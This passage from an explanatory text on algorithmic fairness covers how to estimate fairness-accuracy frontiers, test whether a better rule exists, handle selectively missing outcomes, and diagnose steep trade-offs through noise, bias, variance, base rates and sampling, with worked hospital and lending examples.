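δ = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

At 95% confidence, this gives 4.3 points for 1,000 records and 1.4 points for 10,000. The two COMPAS curves differed over a range of accuracy only 4 points wide, so 1,000 records would not be enough to place a classifier within it. Step 3 is harder because a fairness violation is a difference between group rates, not a simple average over records, so the team uses a method based on subsamples.

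The upper end of the interval in step 4 needs little theory. If the analyst is confident that a classifier is at least 74% accurate and has a violation of at most 0.16, then the lowest violation possible at 74% accuracy can't be above 0.16, because this classifier already achieves it. The lower end is harder to establish. To say that no model could do better than some figure, the analyst has to know how close the network came to the best possible curve, and she can't determine that from the calibration records alone.

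On COMPAS, both curves from the well-trained model fell inside the band, while the curve from a deliberately under-trained model had fairness violations above it. The band therefore helped distinguish chance variation from poor training, which the raw curves could not do. Probably no model in the class can achieve a fairness violation below the band.

The guarantee applies to one point on the curve at a time, averaged over possible calibration sets. An analyst who reads off twenty points at 95% confidence should expect up to one of them to be wrong. The simplest correction that covers all twenty together is to divide α by 20, which widens the accuracy margin for 1,000 records from 4.3 to 5.8 points. Nobody can confirm the stated confidence directly on real records, because the true curve is unknown. The band also covers only one class of models, so a steep curve inside a narrow band could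 still reflect a poor choice of class.

### Estimating the outline of the feasible set

In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari estimate the boundary of what any rule could achieve with the given inputs, without restricting the rules to a model class. The frontier is part of that boundary.

They rely on the feasible set being convex. A convex set has no dents, so straight lines pressed against it from every direction trace its whole outline. The support function records how far the set extends in each direction q:

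h(q) = maximum of q₁ × (Blue error) + q₂ × (Red error) over the feasible set

When both entries of q are negative, this amounts to finding the lowest weighted sum of the two errors. In the example of the hospital with four kinds of record, the starting rule has errors of 0.10 for Blue patients and 0.30 for Red patients, so with equal weights the weighted error is 0.20. Reversing the decision on the first kind of record changes the weighted error by (0.02 − 0.06)/2 = −0.02. Reversing the second leaves it unchanged, and reversing the third or fourth raises it. The lowest weighted error is therefore 0.18, which the hospital can find by considering each kind of record separately, without searching over whole algorithms.

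Other weights give other points on the outline, but one weight must be negative to reach the upward-sloping stretch. In this example, the stretch appears with a weight of 7 on Red errors and −1 on Blue errors, which counts mistakes about Blue patients as a benefit.

A real analyst doesn't know the expected loss from each decision and has to estimate it. The February 2024 draft put the estimated losses straight into the formula. The version of June 2025 uses debiased machine learning, a way of limiting the damage that errors in a first-step prediction do to the final estimate. With complete outcome data, the estimator that Liu and colleagues set out in their 2026 extension works like this:

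1. Divide the records into several folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to predict the loss from each decision, given a person's record.
3. Choose a pair of weights. For each person in the held-out fold, pick the decision with the lower predicted weighted loss.
4. Average the losses that follow from the *recorded* outcomes, not the predicted ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other weights.

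Step 4 matters for the overconfident lender described earlier. Its scores implied an accuracy of 84.4%, but its decisions achieve 76.25%, which is what averaging recorded outcomes would have given, apart from sampling error.

Mistakes in step 2 also do less harm than their size suggests. Suppose the predicted difference between two decisions is off by 0.1. The analyst then picks the wrong decision only where the true difference is below 0.1, so each wrong pick loses less than 0.1. If a tenth of the records are that close, the average loss per record is under 0.01. This is why the theory allows methods that learn slowly, such as boosting and neural networks. Their errors need to shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4) for the error of the final estimate to shrink like n^(−1/2).

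The argument fails if many records are exact ties. In the four-kind example, every record of the second kind is a tie under equal weights, and the outline has a straight edge there. Most administrative data contain some inputs that take only a few values, such as sex or a diagnosis code. The 2024 draft suggests adding a little smooth random noise to these inputs. The analyst can make the resulting change to the feasible set as small as they like.

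Liu and Molinari prove that, in large samples, the errors in the estimated support function are jointly normal across all directions. An analyst can therefore search over every possible weighting and still tell how much of what she finds could be due to chance.

### Testing whether a better rule exists

A hospital that already uses an algorithm may only want to know whether another rule dominates it, not what the whole curve looks like. Courts and regulators ask the same question when they look for a less discriminatory alternative.

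The support function lets us check whether a rule is on the frontier by varying the weights. Suppose the hospital's current rule reverses the first and third decisions in the four-kind example, giving errors of 0.19 and 0.25 and a gap of 0.06. With equal weights, its weighted error is 0.22, which is 0.04 above the minimum of 0.18. If the rule were on the frontier, this difference would be zero for some choice of weights on the two errors and the gap. It is at least 0.04 for every choice, so a better rule exists. A rule that reverses the first and second decisions instead has errors of 0.15 and 0.21, which are four percentage points lower for each group, with the same gap.

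The null hypothesis is that no better rule exists, so the smallest difference over all weights is zero. The test rejects it when the estimated difference is too large to be due to chance. Liu and Molinari express other questions in the same way. One is whether banning the use of group identity makes every designer worse off. The answer depends on whether the inputs are strictly group-balanced, which we can check using the two group-optimal points that the support function gives. They also estimate the distance from a given algorithm to the fairest point on the frontier and provide a distribution for the error in that estimate.

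The usual way of setting a critical value fails when the rule being tested really is on the frontier. The estimates of its weighted error and of the minimum then come from the same decisions on the same people, so their random errors cancel and leave no variation. Tossing a coin for each record prevents this cancellation. Heads gives the record a weight of 1.5 in the rule's error and 0.5 in the estimated outline, and tails does the reverse. A bootstrap, which recomputes the result under many random reweightings of the data, then supplies the critical value.

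Liu and colleagues report that, in large samples, the version without coin tosses never rejects a rule on the frontier and always rejects one that falls short by more than a chosen practical threshold. They report that the version with coin tosses has an ordinary false positive rate, such as 5%, but can miss some of those larger shortfalls. Two analysts with identical data could also get different results from the coin tosses in a close case, so an auditor should fix the random seed in advance.

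The June 2025 version of *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* tests its methods on simulated data and then re-evaluates algorithms used in hospital care management. It finds rules on the frontier that are both more accurate and fairer than those algorithms.

### A test that splits the sample

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler way to reach a similar conclusion. The analyst uses one part of the data to train an alternative algorithm and the other part to test whether it improves on the current one. Because she settles on the alternative before looking at the test data, the number of candidates she tried doesn't affect the test's validity.

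Testing both rules on the same people makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose that among 1,000 Red patients the current rule is wrong for 300 and the challenger for 275. If each rule had been tested on a separate sample of 1,000, the difference of 2.5 percentage points would be only 1.2 standard errors. But suppose both were tested on the same patients and disagree on just 95, with the challenger right about 60 and the current rule right about 35. The difference is then 2.6 standard errors, because the 905 patients on whom the rules agree add no noise. The challenger still has to perform well for the other group and on the gap between the groups.

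Liang and colleagues used this method on their medical data, comparing the median p-value from five splits with half the significance level, which is 0.025 for a 5% test. Halving the threshold keeps the false positive rate below 5%. If no improvement exists, each p-value falls below 0.025 at most 2.5% of the time, so the expected share of the five that do is also at most 2.5%. The median falls below 0.025 only if at least three of the five do, which is a share of 60% or more. By Markov's inequality, this happens at most 0.025/0.6 = 4.2% of the time, however closely the splits resemble one another.

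Auerbach and co-authors applied the test to the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and co-authors had studied in 2019. Among patients the algorithm classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The test rejected the hypothesis that reducing the algorithm's disparate impact would necessarily make its predictions less accurate. The apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy therefore came at least partly from how the algorithm was built.

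If the splitting test rejects, it also provides a specific rule that the hospital could adopt. If it doesn't reject, the result is harder to interpret, because the analyst may have trained a weak challenger or kept too few test records. Liu and Molinari's test compares the current rule with the estimated outline of all possible rules, so it doesn't depend on finding one good challenger, but its first-step predictions must be reasonably accurate.

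### When the data leave out some outcomes

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows each person's true outcome, but often she doesn't. A lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan, and a court sees misconduct on bail only from defendants it released. Researchers call these selective labels, and a larger sample of the same kind doesn't fix the problem.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants of two types:

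| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Received a loan | 400 | 100 |
| Repaid | 360 | 60 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 90% | 60% |

A rule that lends to everyone looks 84% accurate, because 420 of the 500 borrowers repaid. But borrowers are mostly type 1, while half of all applicants are type 2. If the applicants without loans would have repaid at the same rate as borrowers of their type, the rule's true accuracy is 75%.

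That "if" is the missing-at-random assumption. As Liu and colleagues state it, among applicants with the same recorded attributes, whether the lender sees an outcome is independent of what the outcome would be. They also require overlap, meaning that every type of applicant has some chance of a loan and some chance of a refusal. Each known outcome is then weighted by the inverse of the chance of seeing it. A type 1 borrower counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 applicants and a type 2 borrower as 1/0.2 = 5, which gives (360 × 1.25 + 60 × 5)/1,000 = 75%.

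Under these two assumptions, the data determine the whole frontier for any measure of loss. Liu and colleagues estimate it with the fold-by-fold method, adding a correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of a loan. They also extend the test for a better rule to this case. The estimate is less precise than one from 500 randomly chosen applicants would be, because it depends heavily on the 100 type 2 borrowers.

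The assumption holds if a lender approves applicants by a lottery whose odds depend only on the recorded attributes. It becomes doubtful when a loan officer or judge uses information that isn't in the records, such as an interview or a letter. Type 2 applicants who got loans may have impressed the loan officer for reasons that also made them more likely to repay. If so, the other Type 2 applicants would have repaid less than 60% of the time, and the rule's accuracy would be below 75%.

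### A better rule whatever the missing outcomes are

Liu and colleagues also examine what an analyst can establish without any assumption about who was selected. They consider yes-or-no outcomes, measuring accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. Demographic parity compares decisions, not outcomes, so the missing data make the two groups' error rates uncertain but don't affect the fairness measure.

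Those error rates are uncertain for the current rule and for every possible rival. The missing people have the same unknown outcomes under both rules, so calculating each rule's worst case separately would be a mistake. The analyst has to compare the two rules under one completion at a time, and there are infinitely many completions, each a full set of guesses for the missing outcomes.

Liu and colleagues prove that she needs to check only one completion. She fills in each missing outcome as if the current rule were right, so that anyone it would accept would have repaid and anyone it would reject would have defaulted. This is the hardest case for a rival rule, so a rival that beats the current rule here beats it under every other completion too. The reason is that a missing outcome affects both rules equally when they agree about a person, and when they disagree, this completion has already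 counted it against the rival.

Suppose a lender's scoring rule rejects a certain type of applicant, and each group of 1,000 contains 100 such applicants. Loan officers overrode the rule and lent to some of them. The table compares two cases and shows how many errors per group the lender would avoid by accepting all applicants of this type.

| | Officers lent to 70, and 60 repaid | Officers lent to 40, and 38 repaid |
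|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes | 30 | 60 |
| Errors avoided if all the missing would default | 60 − 40 = 20 | 38 − 62 = −24 |
| Errors avoided if the missing resemble the borrowers | 71 | 90 |
| Errors avoided if all the missing would repay | 90 − 10 = 80 | 98 − 2 = 96 |

In the first case, accepting this type lowers each group's error by at least 2 percentage points, whatever the missing applicants would have done. Both groups' acceptance rates rise by 10 points, so the difference between them stays the same. The lender can therefore conclude that the new rule is better without a theory of how its officers chose.

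In the second case, 95% of the borrowers repaid, but the change would still make things worse if the 60 people whose outcomes are missing would all have defaulted. For a single type like this one, the guarantee requires that the current rule is *known* to be wrong about more than half of all applicants of that type. A lender that rarely overrides its own rule will seldom meet this requirement.

When such an improvement exists, the method finds the rule with the largest guaranteed gain for whichever group gains less. That rule uses only the recorded attributes, not group membership. If the method finds no guaranteed improvement, the current rule is on the frontier under at least one completion. This is weak evidence for the current rule, because that completion may be absurd. For example, it might assume that none of the other 60 applicants would have repaid, even though 38 of 40 borrowers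 did.

Liu and colleagues also describe the set of all combinations of error rate and disparity that could lie on the frontier under some completion. Different points on the edge of this set may require different guesses about the same people. The edge therefore can't be assumed to be a best-case frontier, since there may be no single population that produces all of it.

The theorem requires every type of applicant to include members of both groups and some known outcomes of each kind. Analysts can check this in the data. A lender with a strict cut-off fails the requirement because it has no repayment records for people below the cut-off. It could meet the requirement by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. This would also make the missing-at-random assumption true by design, if the records include everything that determines an applicant's odds of getting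 a loan.

As of October 2026, the method without assumptions applied only to a known distribution of records, not yet to a finite sample. Liu and colleagues were still working on a statistical test for it, along with software and applications to real data. The test for data missing at random already has a proof that its false positive rate is correct in large samples.

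## How to find the data problem behind a steep trade-off

Once an analyst has ruled out chance as the reason for a steep curve, she can split each group's error into parts that need different remedies. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits it into noise, bias and variance.

### Noise, bias and variance

Noise is the error of the best possible rule with the given inputs. It exists because people with identical records can have different outcomes. To define the other two parts, imagine collecting the training data many times and training the same kind of model each time. The majority vote of these models is the main prediction. Bias is the error that arises where the main prediction differs from the best rule, and variance is the error that arises because individual models differ from the main prediction. For each group,

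error = noise + bias + variance

so the gap between the groups is

error gap = |(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|

In the invented hospital, the best rule for each group alone has an error of 0.08 for Blue patients and 0.27 for Red patients. Suppose the rest of algorithm A's error divides like this:

| Part | Blue | Red | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
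| Noise | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.19 | New features |
| Bias | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 | A better model class |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | More patients |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |

Bias and variance keep a trained model away from the population frontier, while noise determines where that frontier lies. Separating bias, variance and noise is therefore a finer version of the split between epistemic and aleatoric discrimination. If the hospital removed the bias and variance, it would make fewer errors in both groups and narrow the gap from 0.40 to 0.19.

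The remaining gap of 0.19 is harder to close. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap unless it gets new information or adds bias or variance. Without new information, the hospital would have to raise the Blue error to 0.27, which lowers overall accuracy by 9.5 points if the groups are equal in size. If a new blood test cut the Red noise to 0.15, equalizing the errors would lower accuracy by only 3.5 points.

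The parts can also cancel out. Suppose Blue noise is 5 points higher than Red noise, Red variance is 5 points higher than Blue variance, and the biases are equal. The error gap is zero, and collecting more Red records would create one by reducing Red variance.

For yes-or-no decisions, the formula weights noise and variance. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain record are ill. The best rule is to treat them all, which leaves an error of 0.20, the noise. If one training set in ten produces a model with the opposite rule, the expected error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The variance is 0.10, so the formula counts only 0.16 of the 0.20 noise. If seven in ten do, the main prediction is wrong, and variance lowers the error.

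### Estimating each part

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The analyst draws bootstrap samples of the training data, trains a model on each, and counts how often the models' decisions for each group differ from their majority vote.

She can also plot a learning curve, which shows a group's error as the number of training records n grows. Chen and colleagues model it as

error ≈ αn^(−β) + δ

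where δ is the error that remains with unlimited records of the same kind. Suppose the hospital fits 0.8n^(−0.5) + 0.42 to its Red patients. The error is 0.50 with the present 100 records, and would be 0.46 with 400 and about 0.43 with 10,000. Most of the Red error is therefore noise and bias, which more records of the same kind can't remove.

The floor δ is hard to estimate because the other term dominates at practical sample sizes. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data, where they knew the true noise and could compare it with extrapolations from samples of different sizes.

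Noise is harder to estimate than variance. One approach is to find people with very similar records and see how often their outcomes differ. Other approaches measure how far apart the positive and negative cases lie. Chen and colleagues tried three methods on the Adult census records.

| Method | Noise for men | Noise for women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
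| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

The ranges for men in the first two rows don't overlap, so they can't both be right. The only finding the methods share is a higher upper bound for men, so an analyst should trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

Even if the difference in noise is real, much of it could come from the base rates, as in the chronic illness data, rather than from records that describe men badly. About 30% of the men in Adult earn over $50,000, compared with about 10% of the women.

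An analyst can't measure bias directly without knowing the noise, but she can compare the bias of two kinds of model. Noise is a property of the data, so it cancels when she subtracts one model's gap from the other's. After she allows for variance, the difference in bias remains. The cancellation is exact for squared error but only approximate for yes-or-no decisions, because the weight on noise depends on the model. The comparison can show that a linear model fits one group badly, though the better model may still have some bias.

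If noise accounts for most of the gap, the next step is to find where new features might help. Chen and colleagues group people into clusters and look for those with unusually large gaps. Among executives and managers in Adult, their model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. They suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

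### When one group's cases are harder to tell apart

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the trade-off to noisier measurement of one group. Noisy measurements make positive and negative cases look more alike, so they reduce what the team calls the group's separability. Let P₀(x) be the distribution of features among a group's negative cases and P₁(x) the distribution among its positive ones. The team measures separability by their Chernoff information:

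C = −min over 0 < u < 1 of log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 for every u, and C is zero. C increases as the distributions overlap less. When positive and negative cases are equally common, the best rule's error is at most e^(−C), so a higher C means a lower upper bound on the error.

The team's example uses exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. For such curves, C is the squared distance between their means, divided by 8. The error rates below follow from the same curves.

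| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of negative cases | 0 | 1 |
| Mean score of positive cases | 4 | 4 |
| Chernoff information | 2 | 9/8 |
| Most accurate cut-off | 2 | 2.5 |
| Positive cases rejected | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Negative cases accepted | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The most accurate cut-offs violate equal opportunity, because they reject the disadvantaged group's positive cases almost three times as often as the other group's. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 equalises these rejection rates at 2.3%. But the rule then accepts 15.9% of that group's negative cases, and its error rate for the group rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

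Dutta and colleagues prove that any difference in separability creates this conflict, at least when they measure error by its Chernoff bound. A second exam with means of 1 and 2 would raise the disadvantaged group's C to 5/4. With equal opportunity, that group's error would then fall from 9.1% to 7.3%.

The claim that measurement causes the difference depends on an assumption about true features, such as ability, that nobody observes. The team assumes that in this "construct space", the most accurate classifiers already satisfy equal opportunity. It treats the recorded features as distorted versions of the true ones, with distortion that can be worse for one group, and it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. The main analysis assumes equal numbers of positive and negative cases and unlimited data, so neither base rates nor small samples affect its results.

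The team then proves that there are always ideal distributions for the disadvantaged group under which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the exam example, the group's negative cases would score 0 on average instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 would then be both fair and optimal.

An analyst can't use this proof to determine whether her measurements are faulty, because the construction works whenever separability differs between groups, including when an illness really is harder to predict in one of them. The team also acknowledges that many ideal distributions can fit the same data. To conclude that the measurements are at fault, she needs outside evidence, such as a test that separates the cases more clearly.

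### A steep curve from perfect data

Under demographic parity, even perfect data can produce a steep curve. Suppose two groups of equal size have repayment rates of 52.5% and 40%. A perfect predictor accepts exactly the people who would repay, so its selection gap is 12.5 percentage points. To close the gap, the lender must reject people in the first group who would repay, accept people in the second who wouldn't, or both. These mistakes are equal in number to 12.5% of one group, or 6.25% of all applicants.

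The lender with eight types of applicant had the same two base rates but could predict repayment only roughly.

| | Eight-type example | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no fairness limit | 76.25% | 100% |
| Selection gap | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Accuracy with no selection gap | 73.75% | 93.75% |
| Accuracy lost (points) | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Accuracy lost per point of gap closed | 0.1 | 0.5 |

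The perfect predictor's curve is five times as steep. The lender in the first column has borderline applicants, and accepting one with a 40% chance of repaying adds only 0.2 expected mistakes. A perfect predictor has no borderline applicants, so each changed decision adds a whole mistake.

Better data can therefore make the curve steeper under demographic parity. An analyst who treated a steep curve as a sign of bad data would prefer the lender's rough records to perfect ones, even though the perfect predictor is 20 points more accurate when the selection gap is zero. Comparing the heights of the curves as well as their slopes would avoid this mistake.

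*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) uses the same construction, starting from a perfect classifier and swapping decisions until the selection rates match. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives a limit that also applies to imperfect predictors. Under demographic parity, at least one group must have an error of at least half the difference in base rates, so at least 6.25% here. The perfect predictor can reach this limit in both groups by accepting 46.25% of each. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a related limit on the groups' joint error. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), the more the base rates differ, the more unfairness a set of features must permit to keep the same predictive signal.

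If a demographic parity curve is steep, the analyst can redraw it with the error gap instead. A perfect predictor has no error gap even when base rates differ, so if the new curve is almost flat, differing base rates are the likely cause of the steepness.

### Checking how much base rates explain

Base rates can also affect the error gap when predictions are imperfect, as with men's incomes in Adult. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, trained on representative data, will usually perform differently across groups. The paper proposes reweighting the whole population to match one group on a chosen characteristic, then comparing the errors again.

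The hospital's algorithm A is wrong for 30% of all patients and 50% of Red patients, a difference of 20 points. Among all patients, it is wrong for 40% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Half of all patients are ill, compared with 60% of Red patients. If the hospital reweights the population so that 60% are ill, the error becomes

0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.32

The Red error is still 18 points higher, so the base rate explains only 2 of the 20 points.

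The hospital could also reweight the population to match Red patients' recorded features. If the difference then disappears for a group-blind model, the features may predict illness in the same way for both groups, and Red patients may just have more records that are hard to classify. Pfohl and colleagues compared two census tasks and found that features explained more of the racial differences in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

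This test can't distinguish the best possible model from one that fits the data badly, because their errors can look the same after reweighting. It is also uninformative when the features almost reveal a person's group, since the two groups then have few comparable records.

An analyst can also use measures that don't depend on the base rate, such as AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups of patients on whom a model performed unusually well or badly. Across these groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and base rates from 8% to 61%. But AUROC also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89, so base rates couldn't explain all of the differences in performance.

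### Tests with known causes

Researchers can test a diagnosis by damaging a dataset in a known way. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did this with seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). They removed 80% of the disadvantaged group's training records and tested the models on undamaged data. The average difference in true positive rates changed by no more than three percentage points on any dataset. Mislabelling a fifth of the group's positive cases usually did more harm. On Adult, it raised the difference between men and women from 8 to 21 points.

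A model can learn about a small group from a large one if the same patterns hold in both, so a low headcount is weak evidence that a small sample causes the gap. The learning curve is a better check because it shows whether the group's error is still falling as records are added.

Headcounts can even be misleading, because the largest group may have the worst data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) simulated groups of patients who differed only in which tests the hospital had recorded. The largest group had only very noisy tests, so even the best predictions for it were little better than chance. The smallest group had the least noisy tests and the lowest achievable loss.

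To detect faulty labels, Ceccon and colleagues combine two differences in AUROC, one within groups and one across them. Their measure rose as they added wrong labels and stayed fairly steady when they removed records or added features that revealed group membership. But they didn't test it on features that predict poorly for one group, and such features should also lower that group's AUROC. They acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data about groups that really differ.

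The effect of missing values can be tested more directly, by deleting the same fields from the complete records and retraining the model. *MASH-Bench* (2026) did this with a model for classifying the risk of mass shootings, which had failed on a source of records that lacked five fields, including age and mental health. With those fields deleted from every source, the retrained model found none of the highest-risk cases in the sources that had been complete. The missing fields alone were enough to reproduce the failure. A hospital could run the same test by deleting from Blue patients' records whatever is missing from Red patients' records.

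Automatic diagnosis is less reliable when several faults occur together. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used 16 simulated disease tasks to test a tool that attributes a disparity either to the model's reliance on misleading features or to wrong labels. The tool measures how much predictions change when those features take another group's values, and how far predictions are from recorded outcomes.

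| Simulated condition | Result |
|---|---|
| One cause or none | 144 of 144 cases correct |
| Both causes present | Blamed the model in 21 of 48 cases and the labels in 27 |
| Model at fault, but the tool checked the wrong features | Found no material disparity in 36 of 48 cases and blamed the labels in 12 |

The tool got its perfect score under unusually favourable conditions, because it could compare each case with a matched simulation that had no disparity. A real hospital wouldn't have such a simulation. When the tool checked the wrong features, its output included no warning.

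A test can also fail to find a gap because the sample is too small. In the same simulations, the differences in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting this detection limit next to each result.

### Matching causes to checks

An analyst should check the labels first, because the other checks measure error against them. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that setting a model's threshold on correct labels instead of biased ones changed its measured performance for different groups of mammogram patients. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), mislabelling a quarter of one group's positive cases harmed that group more when the features made it easy for a model to tell the groups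 apart.

A steep trade-off may have several causes at once, so the analyst should repeat the remaining checks after fixing each problem.

| Cause | Sign in the frontier | Check that helps separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | The curve shifts between random splits and lies below the estimated population frontier | Plot the group's learning curve: its error should still be falling, and retraining on bootstrap samples should change many of its decisions |
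| Weak features | The population frontier itself is low, often with an upward stretch on the plot of group errors | Add records and try flexible models: neither should help much, while a trial of a new feature should lower the group's error |
| Missing values | The frontier is low and may move when the analyst fills the blanks differently | Delete the same fields from the other group's records: its error should rise in a similar way |
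| Restrictive model | Trained models stay below the population frontier even with more records, or accuracy drops suddenly | Train a more flexible model on the same records and features: the error gap should narrow after allowing for variance |
| Differing base rates | The curve is steep under demographic parity but much flatter with the error gap | Reweight the groups to the same base rate and compare their AUROC: much of any remaining error gap should disappear |
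| Faulty labels | No reliable sign, because the same labels determine the measured accuracy | Have experts recheck a random sample from each group, then redraw the curve with the corrected labels |

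## What more data and new features do to the frontier

More records can bring a trained model closer to the population frontier, but only new information about each person can move that frontier. In the invented hospital example, unlimited records would remove algorithm A's variance, while the new blood test would cut the noise for the Red group from 0.27 to 0.15.

| Change | Blue error | Red error | Gap | Best possible errors (Blue, Red) |
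|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08, 0.27 |
| Unlimited records from both groups | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08, 0.27 |
| Unlimited records from Red patients only | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.08, 0.27 |
| New blood test, same number of records | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.08, 0.15 |

The third row assumes that extra Red records don't affect predictions for Blue patients, and the last row assumes that the test adds no variance. Either assumption could be wrong, because extra Red records can pull a shared model towards whatever suits Red patients, and a new test gives the model one more pattern to learn from the same small sample.

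### Three prediction tasks

Chen and colleagues estimated how much the gaps in three real tasks would narrow with more records. They trained models on random samples of increasing size, kept at least 20% of the data for testing, and averaged each group's error over 50 trials. They then fitted a learning curve to the errors and extended it to larger samples.

The first task was to predict income from the Adult census records with a random forest.

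| Mistake | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Estimated gap with unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a high earner | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 | about 4 |
| Taking a low earner for a high one | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 | about 8 |

The gap in missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. A company with only 1,000 records could therefore partly close this gap by collecting more records instead of giving up accuracy. The other gap would be about as wide with unlimited records as it is now. These figures are rough, since the margin of error on the women's 44.8% is 6.4 points, more than the whole gap in that row.

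The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Errors were highest for patients whose recorded ethnicity was "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. White patients made up 71% of the total but didn't have the lowest error, so group size can't explain the ranking. Death rates can't fully explain it either, because Black and Hispanic patients had very different errors despite similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%). Some of the gaps narrowed as the training sample grew.

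Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as Other, and more notes didn't necessarily lower it. Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results and more detailed histories for these patients, but they didn't test whether this would help.

The third task was to predict star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were for books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Using more words as features lowered the errors but didn't narrow the gap. Adding reviews of women's books had a much larger effect. The team held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. When the numbers were equal, the error for women's books was far below the error for men's.

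The fitted curves for this task level off at 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's, and the team infers from this that noise explains almost none of the gap. If these floors were accurate, a model with enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly. That is hard to believe, since readers who write similar reviews often give different star ratings. The experiment with extra reviews of women's books is better evidence because it didn't depend on extrapolating beyond the available data.

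### How a small sample shifts errors between groups

A small sample can also move errors from one group to the other, as Fallah and colleagues show for linear models with squared error. In the earlier example of a blood marker, severity rises by 2 for each unit of the marker in Blue patients and by 1 in Red patients. A designer who weights the groups equally wants a shared slope of 1.5. If d is the fitted slope minus this target, then

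change in the weighted error = d²

change in one group's error = d² + 2d × (target slope − that group's own best slope)

If the sample gives a slope of 1.6, the weighted error rises by only 0.01, but the Red error rises by 0.11 and the Blue error falls by 0.09. Halving d would cut the rise in the weighted error to a quarter, but the shift between the groups only to about half. A hospital that watches only the weighted error may therefore stop collecting records too early.

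If the sample had given 1.4, Blue patients would have lost instead. Fallah and colleagues prove that, for a simple pattern of features and large samples, each group has a nearly even chance of gaining from estimation error. The two groups can't both gain, because the weighted error never falls below its minimum.

If the designer already knows how the features vary in each group, both groups lose on average across many samples, and the group whose features vary more loses more. If the marker's standard deviation were twice as large in Red patients, missing the target slope by the same amount would cause them four times as much loss on average. Even in simulations with 30 records from each group, the group with more varied features lost more. When the features varied equally in both groups, losses were roughly equal even with 50 records from one group and 30 from the other.

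A lender often knows how the features vary, because it sees every applicant's characteristics but only some applicants' repayments. The method with the best worst-case performance is then to fit each group separately and use that knowledge to combine the two models. A designer who doesn't know how the features vary should fit one weighted regression to all the records. Her expected loss has an additional part that grows with the square of the difference between the groups' best models, because she doesn't know exactly what the right compromise between them is. Records without outcomes, which are often cheap, can therefore bring a model closer to the target.

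The simulations also show that designers who put nearly all the weight on one group systematically got errors that matched a more even weighting. For the whole curve, the guaranteed limit on the distance between intended and actual errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many records from both groups.

### Dividing a sampling budget

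Suppose every record costs the same and the designer knows how the features vary. In the simplest case, Fallah and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of records is

Red records / Blue records = (Red weight × Red noise × Red spread) / (Blue weight × Blue noise × Blue spread)

where noise and spread are the standard deviations of the unpredictable part of the outcome and of the features. If a hospital can afford 900 records, weights the groups equally and finds Red outcomes twice as noisy, it should collect 600 Red records and 300 Blue ones. An equal split would make the expected loss only about 11% larger, so a hospital that doesn't know the noise levels risks little by splitting equally. In one simulation, the rule put 73% of the records in one group, and the best share turned out to be 71%.

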